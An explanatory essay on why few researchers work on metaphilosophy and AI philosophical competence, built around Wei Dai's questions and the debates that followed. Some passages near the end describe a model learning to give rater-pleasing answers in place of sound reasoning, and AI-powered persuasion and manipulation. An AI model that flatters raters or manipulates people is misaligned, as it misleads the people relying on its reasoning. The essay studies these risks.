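# Why so few researchers work on metaphilosophy and AI philosophical competence

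## What did Wei Dai ask, and was he right that almost nobody works on it?

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how people ought to do it. Metaphilosophers ask, for example, what counts as evidence for a philosophical claim, and why arguments about free will or morality can go on for two thousand years without being settled. Most people who study this are academics, but a much smaller group came to it through AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. They think AI systems will face philosophical questions, or advise people who do, and could get the answers badly wrong. AI philosophical competence is an AI's ability to reason well about questions that people have no agreed method for settling.

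Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency, including his 1998 proposal for b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin. On 1 September 2023 he published *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. He asked why "virtually nobody else" was interested in metaphilosophy or in making AI philosophically competent, even as artificial general intelligence (AGI) got closer and other areas of AI safety started to attract more money and talent. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

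Four years earlier, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai had described philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them or when they have no established method for answering it. Philosophers have nothing like a mathematical proof to end a dispute. Dai compares their work to a computer program that may revise its output any number of times and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer. Someone watching the program never knows whether the current answer is the last one. Because philosophy is so slow, he argues, working on methods is more worthwhile than working on single problems, as when philosophers turned from individual questions about nature to the question of how science should proceed. Metaphilosophy would do the same for philosophy itself, and Dai wants one account that covers all of philosophy. In a reply under the post, he set the standard for success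 that people should understand what they are doing in philosophy, or should be doing, at least as well as they understand what it means to do mathematics or science.

### Newcomb's problem

A puzzle from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, illustrates what it is like when a question has no agreed method. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A person faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1 million or nothing. The person may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it forecast that the person would take that box alone.

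If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000), while people who take both receive $11,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000). One-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Two-boxers answer that the money is already in place and nothing the person does now can change it, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the million is there ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or not ($1,000 instead of nothing).

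Running the experiment would not settle the disagreement, because both camps already expect one-boxers to walk away richer. They disagree about whether that makes one-boxing rational or whether the predictor is simply rewarding irrationality. When David Bourget and David Chalmers put the question to professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, and the rest were undecided or gave some other answer. In the first survey, in 2009, the figures were 31% and 21%. More philosophers had taken a side by 2020, but the gap between the sides had hardly changed.

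### Dai's path and his questions

In the 2023 post, Dai describes how he came to metaphilosophy by way of decision theory. He was interested in science at about 10 and in the philosophy of science at about 15. At about 20 he turned to probability theory, which seemed to explain elegantly how science works but left puzzles about observers who can be copied or can forget. He moved to decision theory at about 25, because he thought that probability rested on it and that it might matter for AI. He and others made some progress on both subjects but didn't fully solve either. At about 35 he asked where decision theory comes from, concluded that it comes from philosophers trying to do philosophy, and turned to metaphilosophy. Each step seemed obvious to him, but he estimates that 90–99% of the people who had come that far didn't take the next one.

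By 45, Wei Dai was making little progress on metaphilosophy alone, and he put four questions to his readers. His main question was why almost nobody else was interested. He accepted that the problem might look too hard to solve, but said this would not explain why so few people even warned about it. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned it. He also asked how to recruit people. He could use his fame in cryptocurrency or fund a prize or grants, but he was inclined to do neither, partly because he was unsure of the return, feared attracting people who think poorly, and worried that promoting ideas with his own money would send the wrong signal about their merit. His last question was what the neglect implies about how the transition to advanced AI will go and how philosophically competent other civilisations in the universe are likely to be.

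Dai wrote in 2019 that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably waste an astronomical amount of value if it were guided by wrong philosophical ideas. He gave the example of whether insects and simple learning algorithms deserve moral concern, an open question. A civilisation that answered it wrongly could repeat the error on an enormous scale. Even successful intent alignment, which means making an AI try to do what its users or developers want, would leave that danger wherever the users themselves are mistaken.

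Dai had privately asked four people in AI safety why they weren't working on metaphilosophy. One expected the builders of the first AGI to make uploads (working copies of human minds run on computers) and leave the philosophy to them. Another was confident of a solution but too busy to write it up. A third kept metaphilosophy at the back of their mind while working on other things. The fourth thought it important and too neglected, but felt better suited to intent alignment. Four acquaintances are too few to represent the field, but all of them had given the question some thought, and none was working on it as a main occupation.

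### Academic philosophers

Dai's claim that virtually nobody is interested in metaphilosophy was literally false when he made it. The journal *Metaphilosophy* has appeared since 1970. Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) drew a large response, and experimental philosophers have spent some twenty years testing whether the intuitions philosophers rely on are shared across different groups of people. Probably hundreds of people publish on philosophical method at least occasionally.

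Dai's complaint makes more sense as a claim about purpose. He wants an account of good philosophical reasoning that would help people build AI that reasons well, and few academics have that aim. He returned to the point in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025. Six years earlier, he had posted a list of AI alignment problems that philosophers might help with. A few philosophers told him it was helpful or said they would think about working on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete follow-up. He had hoped that a significant fraction of the profession would turn to such problems once AGI was visibly closer, but he now called the reality "nearly the completely opposite".

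The philosopher Dai was writing to guessed that, out of many thousands in the profession, perhaps 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or with effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Most of those 50 work on something other than metaphilosophy. Dai acknowledged relevant work by William MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith, two of the best-known members of the group, but as far as he knew, neither was then working close to full time on alignment.

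### Research for the sake of AI

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a survey of AI safety research from November 2023, includes a headcount of people who study ideal philosophical reasoning because of AI, made at almost the same time as Dai's post. It lists metaphilosophy in an appendix under "Meta, mysteries, more", with one name, Wei Dai, and an estimate of "probably <1 FTE" (an FTE, or full-time equivalent, is the work of one full-time person). For comparison, the survey estimates 3 FTEs for a line of formal work on keeping AI open to correction, 15 for one programme on cooperation between AIs, and about 40 for Google DeepMind's safety researchers. Its author warned that it probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and it could easily have missed people who think about metaphilosophy in their spare time. But the entry is very close to what Dai himself had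 reported.

LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Meta-Philosophy*, supports the same conclusion. In early 2025 it listed 38 posts written over about fourteen years. Dai had written nine of them, including the oldest, from July 2010. A few others are close to his concerns, such as a 2018 post arguing that metaphilosophical competence cannot be separated from alignment. Several have little to do with AI or philosophical method, such as one proposing 22 axioms to unify physics and metaphysics. The index will miss relevant posts that nobody tagged, so it is better evidence of who kept returning to the subject than of how much work exists.

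Meanwhile, AI safety grew quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 400 FTEs in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, with about 600 of the latter in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It sorted organisations into categories, none of which was metaphilosophy. The nearest technical category was agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents and their goals are. Three active organisations in that category had 8 FTEs between them, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the largest, closed its technical programme in 2024. The author worked from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and described the final numbers as intuitive guesses, and one commenter argued that the total was probably 50–100% too low. An error of that size would change metaphilosophy's share of the field very little.

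Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a successor to the 2023 survey, has no heading for metaphilosophy among its theory agendas. Related work appears under agent foundations, where the stated aims include "philosophical clarity" about agency, decision theory and concepts. The outputs there include an essay on the foundational topics that aligned AIs should prioritise before anyone takes irreversible decisions. The reviewers concede that they mostly capture problems on which someone can already write a paper. The review may therefore omit metaphilosophy even if people are working on it, so the missing heading is weaker evidence than the explicit 2023 estimate.

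The most visible attempt to bring in new people came from AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. In April 2024, less than eight months after Dai had wondered aloud about funding a prize, AI Impacts' *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 and named Dai as one of five judges. The results came out that October in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. There were 90 entries. Dai had withdrawn from the formal judging because of timing. The other judges dropped the planned first prize of $10,000 and spread the money more evenly:

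| Winner | Subject | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Rudolf Laine | How much of wisdom is stored-up past experience, and what AI does to it | $7,000 |
| Thane Ruthenis | A working definition of philosophy and wisdom | $6,000 |
| Chris Leong | Ways of training wise AI systems | $4,000 |
| Gabriel Recchia | Whether people should just build more datasets | $3,000 |
| Ten runners-up | Various | $500 each |

Ninety entries is a lot for a subject with less than one full-time researcher, and suggests that many more people will write about it when someone asks and offers to pay. It is weaker evidence of how many will keep working on it, because an essay takes days or weeks, and most entries concerned some part of a broad theme that included wisdom as well as philosophy.

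Of the four top winners, only Ruthenis tried to say what philosophical reasoning is. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis treats it as the search for new ontologies, meaning sets of high-level concepts that let people study parts of the world separately. Suppose the low-level facts L₁, L₂ and so on are full descriptions of individual trees. A good high-level concept H, such as "tree", captures what they share, so that for someone who already knows H, the other trees carry almost no further information about any one of them: P(Lᵢ | H, all other L) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H). Only accidental detail remains, such as the number of leaves. On this account, philosophy is finding an H that nobody had before, while applying a known H to new cases is ordinary thinking, however sophisticated. Ruthenis also blames the lack of such a definition for the field's failure to grow and attract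 funding.

Two judges who are academic philosophers were interested but unconvinced. David Manley of the University of Michigan thought Ruthenis had described one characteristic thing philosophers do, but that theoretical physicists do it too. Bradford Saad of Oxford thought the definition captured at best a fairly narrow aspect of philosophy, and found little sign in the essay of deep familiarity with the discipline. The essay directly addressed Dai's question and won second prize, yet these specialists did not recognise their own subject in it, which suggests that the academic and AI circles were still far apart in 2024.

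Since then, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI, has come closest to being an institutional home for these questions. It had about eight full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 headcount. In its *Better Futures* essays of that year, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse asked, among other things, whether people would converge on the right values if they had the chance. In June 2026 Forethought published an interview in which Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Another episode of the same podcast covers whether anyone could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, and Forethought published an essay on the subject in July 2026. So the 2023 complaint that no podcast on AI risk ever raised the problem no longer holds. In mid-2026,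 commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether any of this work is metaphilosophy in Dai's sense.

### Testing and training models

Work on how well existing models reason about philosophy is scattered, and much of it goes under other names. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of test questions on problems like Newcomb's, and Arb Research lists it among tools for handling several AIs at once. In AI Impacts' announcement, two of the competition's judges described their related research. Linh Chi Nguyen was working on the decision theories of AI systems and was interested more broadly in their philosophical capabilities and inclinations. Saad's research topics included the risk that future AI agents cause catastrophes through philosophical errors.

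On the training side, Leong's winning essays compare four ways to produce a wise AI. Developers could train it to imitate people they consider wise, or optimise it on human demonstrations and feedback. They could also work out what wisdom is and build from those principles, or supply decision-makers with many wise sayings and anecdotes. Only building from principles requires the kind of theory Dai is asking for. People can therefore work on training without any progress in metaphilosophy, which is one reason to count the two kinds of work separately.

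People at AI companies are best placed to do such training. Dai wrote in 2025 that the only philosopher he knew of in AI alignment was Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, which develops Claude. He argued that alignment teams had "virtually no professional philosophical oversight" and were relying on their own philosophical beliefs. He compared this to "trying to build a particle collider or fusion reaction with no physicists".

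His count was too low, at least by the end of that year. Arb Research's entry for Anthropic lists Askell as head of the team that shapes its models' character, and also lists Carlsmith and Ben Levinstein, who both trained as philosophers. Google DeepMind has employed the political philosopher Iason Gabriel for years. But the wider comparison still supports Dai. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff across the industry work, in some sense, on adjusting models' behaviour by training on their outputs, compared with the four philosophers named here. Hiring a philosopher also doesn't mean that a company is working on philosophical competence. Deciding what character a model should have takes philosophical judgement, but it is a different job from finding out whether the model can reason through a question that its trainers cannot answer.

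### The premise in late 2026

Dai's premise that almost nobody works on metaphilosophy is false of academia, as it was in 2023, unless one counts only the academics who work on it with AI in mind. There are few of them, and there is little sign that their number has grown much.

It is still largely true that almost nobody studies ideal philosophical reasoning for the sake of AI. The 2023 estimate was under one full-time equivalent (FTE). A generous guess for 2026 is a few FTEs, counting the part of Forethought's time that goes to such questions, some agent foundations theorists, and the competition entrants who continued this work. That is well under 1% of a field that already had about 1,100 FTEs in 2025.

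The premise that almost nobody works on this is now least accurate for testing and training. Several researchers now study models' philosophical reasoning as a subject in its own right, and at least one leading company employs more than one philosopher. No survey counts these people as a group, but judging by the names that turn up, "almost nobody" is now too strong, though "very few" would still be fair.

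## Do researchers stay away because the problem looks unsolvable or unreal?

Several people who answered Dai in 2023 said they cared about metaphilosophy but had decided to spend their time on other things. Some thought nobody could make progress on it, and others doubted there was anything to make progress on. Beliefs like these can explain the neglect without justifying it, because they may be mistaken. There may also be good reasons to leave the problem alone that didn't influence anyone's decision.

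### No workable line of attack

One commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* mostly agreed with Dai but struggled to see a workable approach to the problem. Another thought that solving metaphilosophy would require solving much of philosophy first, which might be impossible because philosophy covers the whole universe and how people know about it. A third appealed to the halting problem, the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

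Dai's standard for success is that people understand philosophy as well as they understand mathematics, which is a lower standard than these objections assume. Mathematicians know what a proof is, even though the halting problem implies that no procedure can settle every mathematical question. Similarly, someone could in principle know what makes a philosophical argument good without having an answer to the question of free will.

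It would still be hard to know when anyone had succeeded. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against fresh human reasoning. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on answers that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai replied that every model might fail on some class of problems that nobody had thought of yet, so nobody would test for it.

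There is little direct evidence of how hard metaphilosophy is. Dai's slow progress working alone is weak evidence of what a team could do. He thinks metaphilosophy may take several decades at least, judging by the philosophy of mathematics and metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether any are true. He doesn't expect a breakthrough, but thinks one is more likely than in metaethics, where many more people have already looked for easy solutions. Dai wants the solution to be so convincing that everyone ends up accepting it, and no theory in metaethics has come close to that.

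Dai first responded to the problem's apparent intractability by saying that people should at least raise the alarm. He later extended this into a case for a long pause in AI development. He argued that people may need to solve metaphilosophy to defend themselves against AI-powered persuasion and manipulation. If that takes decades and persuasive AI arrives sooner, he thought, only a pause of similar length would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also worried that if a movement to solve such problems didn't admit early on that there may not be enough time, its members would tie their careers and identities to having solutions and be harder to convince later that a pause was necessary.

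Some commenters doubted that a pause would help. One pointed out that people have worked on some of these problems for centuries, so another decade might make little difference. Another thought that no achievable pause would be long enough. An academic philosopher who works on AI safety told Dai that many colleagues would love a pause but saw no point in calling for one, because it wouldn't happen and they would rather put their reputations behind requests that might succeed. Dai answered that a blog post or a tweet takes little effort, and that if everyone who wants a pause keeps quiet, nobody will find out how many there are. In late 2025, Dai was still puzzled that philosophers who publish estimates of existential risk from AI put it at around 10% and don't treat the difficulty of philosophy as a further reason to pause.

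Intractability is a good reason for many individual researchers to work on something else, particularly if they are making progress elsewhere. It doesn't justify silence, because people can warn about an unsolved problem without making progress on it. It also explains less than one might expect, since none of the four people Dai had asked privately said the problem was too hard, and one was confident of having a solution. Intractability may matter more to newcomers. One commenter thought more people would join Dai if he had concrete progress to show, because people are drawn to a new field when its problems are shown to be tractable.

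### Reasoning without feedback

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, thought that people go wrong when they reason abstractly for long stretches "without regular contact with reality". Physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to get evidence about fundamental questions, and Leahy expected philosophers to need some equivalent, such as founding institutions, building new technology or persuading people. He thought that building a company would clear up more of his philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation. He also expected that anyone who really solved metaphilosophy could do extraordinary things, such as inventing new forms of science very quickly.

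In the Alignment Forum copy of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asked which philosophical questions acting in the world would clarify and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy replied that it had made him less confused about practical decisions and his own values, but he didn't name a philosophical dispute that anyone had settled this way. Examples may be hard to find because no experiment would settle some philosophical questions, such as Newcomb's problem.

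Another commenter claimed, more modestly, that people learn rules of thumb in fields with feedback, such as science, and then try them on philosophical questions, where the rules fail more often than they work. The further someone moves from the conditions in which a rule was tested, the larger the likely error. The commenter's main example was the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

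Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. They should consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so the buyer loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If they were only 40% confident in each outcome, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for $0.80 and collect $1. They can avoid a certain loss only if the two probabilities add up to 1. Philosophers use arguments of this kind to show that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

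The example supports the commenter's account of where philosophical ideas come from, because gamblers find out quickly when they have priced their bets badly. But a gambler's losses don't show that inconsistent beliefs are irrational in someone who never bets. Showing that would take a further philosophical argument, which can't be tested by betting.

Dai had already offered his own path to updateless decision theory as a counterexample. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. He couldn't identify any rules of thumb from a field with feedback that had led him to the theory. The closest was the idea that computer science is exciting and worth applying to philosophy, which is too coarse to explain detailed reasoning or to help anyone build a philosophically competent AI.

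Dai did get feedback from other people, though. In a discussion that now appears with *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, he recalls that he hadn't thought to question the academic view that two-boxing is rational until Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hinted at an unpublished theory. Dai built his theory from a guess at Yudkowsky's idea, his own work, and other discussions on LessWrong. Criticism can catch mistakes, but less reliably than an experiment, since a whole community can share a mistake.

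Leahy's objection is good advice about how to do philosophy, but it is a poor reason for everyone to avoid metaphilosophy, because people and AI systems will have to take some position on questions such as the moral status of insects, with or without feedback. One LessWrong commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that philosophers need reliable methods more than scientists do because they can't keep returning to things they can check. Still, the objection does keep some people away. Leahy said he had followed a path like Dai's and then "jumped back down" when most of the higher levels struck him as confusing nonsense.

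### No correct method

Leahy also thought it plausible that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people make up their methods. He allowed that there might be something universal to find, as there was with computation. In the 1930s, mathematicians gave several very different definitions of what can be computed, and all turned out to be equivalent. Nothing similar has happened in philosophy. Dai agreed that Leahy might be right and wished more people would study the possibility.

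Another commenter replied that Leahy's view would make the work more urgent. If there is one correct method, a capable enough AI might find it unaided. Otherwise, the AI's method will depend on how its developers happened to train it, so people need to decide which methods they endorse before they hand difficult questions to AI. Leahy's comparison with preferences supports this, since hardly anyone concludes that an AI's preferences don't matter just because there are no right ones.

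The choice of method could make a large difference. One commenter gave the example of priors, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. Suppose two reasoners see evidence that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. One who started at 50% should now be about 91% confident, while one who started at 0.1% should be only about 1% confident. Both have updated correctly. They would come to agree with enough further evidence, but there is often very little evidence on philosophical questions.

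Leahy accepted that this was a reasonable position, but thought the best way to reach a shared choice was to improve global coordination, which would take time. Another commenter thought the choice was already easy, and that Dai was mistaking indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning for uncertainty about a correct answer. Prominent alignment researchers in effective altruism mostly share a style of reasoning that does without objective moral facts and tries to replace obscure concepts with clear ones. The commenter expected to be satisfied with an AI that had learned philosophy from these researchers' judgements. Others who share that style may be satisfied too, but philosophers who believe in objective reasons would have little cause to accept it.

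If no method is correct, researchers would be justified in giving up the search for one, but somebody would still have to choose a method. Doubt that a correct method exists doesn't seem to be why Leahy himself stays away, since he wished he lived in a world where he could justify working on these problems full time.

### Not a natural category

Leahy called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", arguing that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem eventually reaches it. Another commenter thought that "philosophy" is just a name for subjects that still lack agreed criteria of success, so those subjects may have little else in common.

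That commenter proposed starting with a mathematical theory of agents, meaning things that have goals and act on their beliefs. Researchers could then use the theory to model particular cases of philosophical reasoning, such as an agent inventing a theory of agents to improve its own thinking, or an agent turning its vague sense of its values into precise statements. The commenter compared the second case to translating a private language into a public one. In the meantime, the commenter judged philosophical answers by whether they seem intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection.

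Someone else objected that philosophers don't converge partly because their intuitions vary. A formal model could represent both a one-boxer's and a two-boxer's intuitions without showing who is right. A critic in a later discussion went further, arguing that choosing a formalism redefines the problem so that the formalism's solution is correct.

Another proposal was to treat philosophy as one social practice among others. A good enough theory of psychology and society would then explain why philosophers argue as they do, without a separate theory of philosophy. Similarly, programmers don't need a special kind of compiler (a program that translates human-written code into instructions a machine can run) to compile compilers.

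Dai replied that he wants to know how philosophical reasoning should work, much as decision theorists study how people should choose and leave their actual choices to psychologists. He thinks people do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise good philosophy. A convincing theory of how to reason well would help them build AI that does philosophy better than they do, and give them grounds to trust it. His evidence for bad philosophy was the popularity of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but that will persuade only readers who already favour one-boxing.

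The defender of the social view answered that people could develop a general theory of norms and apply it to philosophy. For example, if lying is usually wrong, it is also wrong to lie about philosophy. But this is circular, because people need philosophical methods to develop a theory of norms and need norms to judge which methods are good.

The commenter's solution was bootstrapping. Programmers can write a crude first compiler, use it to compile a better one, and repeat. Similarly, people could use rough norms to improve their methods, then use the improved methods to refine the norms. The commenter admitted that some circular reasoning can't be justified this way, and found the matter confusing too. The analogy is also imperfect because philosophers have no test comparable to running the programs a compiler produces, so an early error could survive every round. Still, the circularity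 is no special reason to avoid metaphilosophy, because work on ordinary philosophical problems also relies on untested methods.

Philosophical reasoning may also be a real category that is wider than philosophy. Ruthenis argues that researchers in any field without a settled framework use the same kind of reasoning as philosophers, who apply it to reality as a whole. If so, a theory of that reasoning would also cover parts of early-stage science.

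This objection could justify working under a different heading, and it may explain why some relevant research doesn't carry the label. It can't explain most of the neglect, because agent foundations, the closest alternative heading, also has very few researchers.

### The 2026 dispute over scope

These arguments came up again in mid-2026 in the comments on one of Dai's short LessWrong posts. One commenter thought that Dai had made the problem far too general, and that a perfect standard of truth for everything was either impossible or out of reach without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The commenter worried that people would use an unsolvable problem to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause, without showing why the problem had to be solved. The commenter also suggested that philosophy and politics together might more easily secure 80–90% of the future's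 potential value than all of it, partly through deals between people with different moral views. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the June 2026 interview with Dai, covers the closely related question of whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions.

The other main participant had reservations about Dai's approach but thought that narrowing the problem too early would lead people back to the strategies they were trying to replace. In this view, most people could work on tractable problems while a few prepared for the possibility that the whole field's thinking is wrong. The claim that existing work already covers the risk is unconvincing, because the people judging that work may be using bad methods. The critic agreed that there were good reasons to pursue a mix of approaches and denied wanting to stop all work on metaphilosophy.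 The two still disagreed about how broad the work should be, but that is a weak reason for so few people to work on it.

The defender of the portfolio also disliked the word "metaphilosophy". It evokes people's preconceptions about philosophy, and Plato, Kant and many others were arguably doing metaphilosophy already. Many readers associate the word with a type of person they would rather avoid. The defender suggested replacements including "rigorous epistemology", "insight-seeking" and "agent foundations", but admitted to not having tried very hard. "Agent foundations" would be an awkward choice because it already names a mathematical research field and would suggest that the theory of agents is the right place to start.

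## Do they expect AI to become good at philosophy without special effort?

Some people in AI safety don't work on metaphilosophy because they expect advanced AI, or something it makes possible, to solve the problem. If they are right, most human work on it now would be wasted. Their reasons are quite different, and each depends on its own assumptions.

### Waiting for uploads, or for a fix

One of the four people Dai asked privately, called Person A in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, thought the first AGI would probably gain a big lead over its rivals. If it was aligned, it would quickly work out how to make uploads, then defer to them on philosophical questions.

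This only works if the lead lasts until the uploads have finished and nobody makes an irreversible decision on bad philosophical grounds in the meantime. Uploads could give philosophy far more thinking time, which would help if human reasoning is slow but reliable. It would help less if people share blind spots, because the copies would have them too. Someone would also have to decide whom to copy. Philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem today would presumably still disagree as uploads, at least at first.

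A commenter had a similar hope that didn't depend on scanning brains. The commenter saw philosophy as how messy, inconsistent minds become more coherent, so developers could build AIs that are messy in the ways people are and hope they would sort out their confusions much as people would. The commenter thought a decent high-level understanding of the brain might be enough, but added that hardly anyone works on human-like AI either.

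Person B, the acquaintance with an unpublished solution, expected AI philosophical competence to be fairly easy. One commenter asked Dai to get even a paragraph or some rough notes. Nobody else can judge or rely on the idea until Person B publishes something.

### A part of intent alignment

Another commenter asked whether Dai's worries all come down to intent alignment. If a user tells an AI to maximise ethical goodness and it pursues whatever plans sound good to the user, it has failed to do what the user meant, so it is misaligned. An aligned AI that was bad at philosophy would try hard to get better, because it would need to find out what the user meant by "ethical goodness". It would also keep its options open in the meantime, so a wrong first guess would do little harm. The commenter thought an AI capable of groundbreaking science would surely think of both steps, and if it didn't,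 people could tell it to take them.

This argument works best for users who are unsure about ethics and say so, and does little to address the problem of users who are confidently mistaken. Keeping options open may also be a disadvantage if a rival's AI acts while the user's AI is still reflecting. And an AI can try hard to improve at philosophy without being able to tell whether it is improving.

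Including philosophical competence in the definition of alignment doesn't get anyone to work on it. Someone else accepted that people could define intent alignment broadly enough to include it, but suspected they might then use that definition to justify research on only a narrow part of what it covers.

### Philosophy as one more science

Other commenters expected philosophical skill to come with general intelligence. One argued that any sufficiently general AI benefits from clearing up confusion in its own concepts. They saw philosophy as conceptual analysis, in which people test definitions against imagined cases. For example, most people who imagine a raven with dark grey feathers would still call it a raven, so being black isn't part of the definition. An AI would need to imagine cases and apply its concepts to them, and neither ability seems unique to philosophy. The commenter worried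 more about powerful but narrow AIs, which might have philosophical blind spots because developers had fixed part of their reasoning in advance.

Dai asked what such an AI should do when people's intuitions conflict, when most people are wrong, or when a question is so new that nobody has an intuition about it. The commenter suspected that most conflicts come from a hidden ambiguity. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers may be asking which general way of making decisions is most useful, while two-boxers may be asking which act is most useful in the situation. This ambiguity might explain the disagreement, but an AI facing the boxes would still have to decide which question to act on.

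Timothy Williamson's work offers academic support for the optimists. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, lists his main claims and applies them to AI. According to the post, Williamson thinks that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He thinks philosophers study knowledge itself, not the word "knowledge", much as ornithologists study birds. They make progress through small contributions by thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre.

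If the methods of philosophy overlap heavily with those of science, an AI that can do science should also be able to do philosophy. And if philosophical progress is incremental, many copies of an AI could work on small problems in parallel.

The post contrasts this with Dai's argument from June 2023. He wrote that people understand the method of science much better than the method of philosophy, and that the two look different, at least on the surface, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for both. The post describes Dai's view as more likely to be right, but not with confidence.

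A commenter added that people have partly formalised mathematics and science but have nothing remotely comparable for philosophy. The commenter's example from science was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence that treats each hypothesis as a computer program that makes predictions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start out more likely, and evidence then rules out those that predict wrongly. No computer can carry this out in full, and the commenter called it very far from perfect, but it gives scientists a precise ideal to compare their reasoning with. The commenter asked why our understanding of philosophy lags so far behind if philosophy is just another science.

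Another commenter pointed out that mathematicians can settle their definitions before they proceed, whereas philosophers have to study concepts while using them. Someone replied that other scientists also depend on words that may mislead them, so the difference may be only one of degree.

Williamson could be right about all this and AI could still lag in philosophy. His claims are about how human researchers work. AI developers also need a way to judge a model's answers during training. They can do this easily in mathematics, because they can check proofs, but not in philosophy, even if mathematicians and philosophers reason in much the same way.

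### Dai's reasons for doubt

When a commenter asked Dai whether language models would be worse at philosophy than at other tasks, he said he wasn't sure, but thought it very risky to rely on them being good at it by default. Even if a model had learned to reason well, its users and developers would still have to recognise good philosophy to elicit it from the model, for instance by choosing which philosophers it should imitate.

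Developers might well disagree about what counts as good philosophy. A commenter with an undergraduate philosophy degree imagined developers training a model to do "exquisite philosophy" in Jacques Derrida's style. Analytic philosophers, who value explicit argument, would call the results bad philosophy, and philosophers in Derrida's tradition would say the same about a model that wrote like an analytic philosopher. Dai agreed that this was a hard part of the problem. He guessed that if nobody solves metaphilosophy in time, developers will pick the training data according to their own taste and everyone else will hope for the best.

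Dai also worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. If the raters can't tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound, they will reward both. A model that had learned good philosophy from its training text could lose it at this stage and learn to give answers that please the raters instead.

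Dai also argued that philosophy may be hard for machine learning in general, or for one type of model, though he didn't know how strong this argument was. Developers might never find out, because the model would be good at producing arguments that people like. Or they might find out only after building it, when nobody would want to tell investors their money was lost.

### The comparison with hands

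In January 2024, Dai compared philosophy with a well-known weakness of image generators, which at the time often drew people with six fingers or two thumbs. He went through the likely causes in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*:

| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of existing data | Poor: most hands in pictures are tiny or partly hidden | Poor: good examples are scarce, and a lot of what carries the label is unhelpful |
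| Share of the training data | Low | Low |
| Making more good data | Easy: take more photographs | Neither quick nor easy |
| Explicit understanding | Good: the anatomy holds no deep mysteries | Poor |
| Checking the results | Easy: anyone can see an extra finger | Hard |

Dai concluded that drawing hands was not a very hard problem in the long run. Image models have become much better at it and now add extra fingers only occasionally. This fits his prediction for a problem with quick feedback, but it is no reason to expect similar progress in philosophy, where that feedback is missing.

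In the comments, Dai suggested some things that machine learning researchers could try without solving metaphilosophy first. They could train a model on good philosophical reasoning and see how well it did. They could also train a copy of a model only to persuade people, then subtract the resulting changes from the original, in the hope of removing persuasive tricks that aren't valid reasoning. But he worried that partial success would create a false sense of security. Almost nobody trusted AI with philosophy in early 2024. If models seemed to improve more than they had, many people might start to trust them and be hard to talk out of it.

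### Adelstein's case for optimism

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote Forethought's July 2026 essay *Can AI do philosophy?* as a visiting scholar there. He thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but somewhat worse than PhD students and professional philosophers.

Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that AIs capable of finding the correct answers to important moral questions are possible in principle. He doesn't say when, and his estimate doesn't cover whether anyone will build such AIs or whether they will appear without special effort. He also thinks that AIs that miss the correct answers will probably still get closer to them than humans do.

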